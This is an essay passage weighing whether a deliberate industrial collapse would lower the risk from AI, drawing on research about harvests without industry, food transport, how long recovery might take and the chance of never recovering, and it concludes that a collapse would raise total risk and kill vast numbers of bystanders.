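A general industrial collapse would stop frontier research almost everywhere within months. A government might keep one data centre running on a dedicated power supply, but it would need to feed and guard the staff, and the centre would lose computing capacity as its chips failed.

The effect on farming would be far more serious. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much harvests would shrink if the world lost its electricity supply and most of its industry. It covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. The researchers used data from farms around the world to work out how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then used these relationships to predict yields with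 little or none of each.

In the first year after an industrial collapse, farmers would still have enough diesel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. Yields would fall by 15% for soybeans, 30% for maize, 32% for rice and 37% for wheat. Once the stocks ran out, losses would rise to 35% for rice, 42% for soybeans and 48% for maize and wheat. Some regions with highly industrial farming, including Central Europe, could lose up to 75%. Africa would lose about 26% on average, since many of its farmers use few industrial products.

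These estimates assume a fairly orderly response. People would slaughter most livestock and live mainly on plants, while farmers kept enough cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure. Trucks would still deliver some supplies in the first year, and people would make enough hand tools. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include shortages of suitable seed or farmers' unfamiliarity with older methods, and they expect most of the factors they left out to make harvests worse. Earlier research had put the overall fall at 60%.

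The world might still grow enough food. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while livestock and biofuels take most of the rest. A harvest 45% smaller would leave roughly the amount people now eat directly. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over.

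But people can still starve when the food is somewhere else. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, think that even pre-industrial yields could feed the world, but warn that losing industry would also cripple transport. They suggest moving people closer to farms, converting ships to sail and using animals to pull vehicles. World food reserves usually last only four to seven months, so governments would have to organise all this in that time, perhaps without telephones or the internet. Few officials have heard of these plans, and many of the plans are untested.

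None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of deaths, but a model of a different disaster shows how much preparation can matter. *Food without sun* models five years of winter and estimates that only about 10% of the world's population would survive without alternative foods, compared with about 70% if such foods were available cheaply enough. Such a winter would damage crops far more than a loss of industry would, but the model also assumes that global trade continues, which it might not after a general collapse.

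For every tenth of the world's population that starved, 800 million people would die, as many as the expected deaths from a 10% risk of extinction. Others would die for lack of insulin, surgery or clean water. Almost all of them would be bystanders who had never worked on AI, so anyone who deliberately caused a collapse would violate nearly every condition that ethical traditions place on using harmful means.

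### Would people rebuild?

A general collapse would delay AI for as long as people took to rebuild industry. Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long that would be in a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She starts with a very bad case, in which survivors lose farming as well as industry and return to hunting and gathering. If they kept their farms, schools and some working power stations, they might recover within decades.

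Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects people to develop it again if the climate allows. A second industrial revolution is harder to predict because the first is the only one that has happened. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and ships that could carry hundreds of tons, but its growth stalled in the 13th century. Historians disagree about whether China was unlucky or lacked something that Britain later had.

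Rodriguez guesses that a farming society starting from scratch would need about 10,000 years to industrialise, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view. She expects survivors to industrialise 3 to 90 times faster because they would have our books, tools and ruins to learn from. That gives a range of roughly 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic view.

Much of her optimism comes from Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her work. His book *The Knowledge* explains how survivors could rebuild technology in stages. For example, they could use a simple kiln to fire the bricks for a better one. They could make tools with basic metalworking, and generators with magnets and wire. Prisoners in the Second World War built radios from razor blades, pencils and cigarette packets. Survivors would also have many books, since the world has about 2.6 million libraries. Some 80,000 of these are in countries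 that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

People can lose a skill even when books and ruins survive. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete for well over a thousand years, even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Books are also a poor substitute for practice in surgery or engineering. Making advanced chips may be even harder to relearn, because much of the skill is held by engineers at a few companies who rarely write it down.

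Survivors would find less fuel than the first industrialists did, because people have already dug up much of the easiest coal to reach. Denkenberger and colleagues list this among the reasons why civilisation might never recover. Rodriguez is less worried. In 2018 a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as Britain produced in 1850, and survivors could mine such a deposit without advanced equipment. They could also use charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, though they would need a lot of forest to make it. She thinks there is probably enough fuel for one recovery or a few, but perhaps not for many.

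In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects people to recover, but he worries enough about survivors lacking coal to see the risk of a collapse as another reason to leave it in the ground. His agreement with Rodriguez is weaker support than it seems, because he guided the larger project that included Rodriguez's draft, and both rely partly on Dartnell.

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She estimates from the long survival of the human genus that natural disasters have about a one in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year, then applies that risk to the time recovery would take. This method leaves out later wars and the possibility that people survive but never industrialise again. Rodriguez has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming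 much harder for a very long time.

### Would AI be safer the second time?

Denkenberger and colleagues expect a loss of industrial civilisation to delay artificial general intelligence significantly, but nobody has a good reason to think the delay would be permanent. People who rebuilt chip factories would want AI for the same reasons people want it now. They might also have less time to prepare for it. Seventy years passed between the first transistor in 1947 and the transformer in 2017, during which people gradually learned what computers could do. A description of the transformer fits in a few pages, and if one survived the collapse, a rebuilt civilisation could go from its first good chips to powerful AI much faster.

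The rebuilders might also be wiser. They could read today's warnings about AI, and memories of the collapse might make them cautious about any technology that could cause another. But the trauma could leave them with harsher values or totalitarian governments. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that a later AI could permanently lock in bad values, although such values might fade during a long recovery. Safety research would stop during the collapse, and much of what researchers know today could be lost.

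Suppose, for the sake of argument, that AI has a 30% chance of causing human extinction if development continues. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that people never recover from a collapse, and that AI is just as dangerous when they rebuild it. The total risk of permanent disaster is then

5% + (95% × 30%) = 33.5%

So the collapse makes things worse even without counting the people it kills. For the collapse to lower the total, the rebuilt world's risk from AI would have to be below about 26%. Higher estimates of the damage from collapse make that condition harder to meet.

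| Chance of never recovering | Basis | Total risk if AI is equally dangerous again | Risk from rebuilt AI must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Rodriguez's lowest odds of recovery | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 5% | Example above | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| 7% | One author's estimate in Denkenberger and colleagues | 34.9% | 24.7% |
| 16% | Conference poll in Denkenberger and colleagues | 41.2% | 16.7% |

The last two rows are approximate, because Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential a collapse would destroy, which is not quite the same as the chance that humanity would never recover. The 7% came from Anders Sandberg, one of the four authors. The 16% came from people at a 2018 effective altruism conference who had just listened to a presentation on the subject and could choose only between wide ranges. Denkenberger and one of his co-authors also work for an organisation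 that promotes preparation for such disasters, so they have some incentive to favour a high figure.

The calculation assumes that permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, even though people would still be alive. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe to include the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and he lists permanent stagnation as one form of it. Toby Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020). On the impersonal view, either event would prevent nearly all the good that future people might have achieved or enjoyed. A population without advanced technology would also remain exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids, one of which would probably kill it eventually. Kaczynski would have called permanent stagnation a success, but only because he saw so little value in what industry makes possible.

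On the person-affecting view, stagnation centuries from now does not matter, and collapse could protect people alive today from AI because they would die before anyone rebuilt it. But collapse would also shorten their lives. If people have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, a 30% risk of immediate extinction from AI reduces that to 28, assuming successful AI adds nothing. If harder work and poorer medicine also left survivors of a collapse with an average of 28 years, people would gain no years from it, even if the collapse killed nobody. If survivors had 32 years, people would gain years on average only if the collapse killed fewer than one person in eight. Any substantial gain in lifespan from successful AI would remove that advantage too.

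Both calculations also compare collapse only with continuing as now. A halt of a few decades could provide much of the useful delay while people kept their food and medicine and researchers continued to work on safety. The halt might fail, but people would still have a functioning civilisation and could try again.
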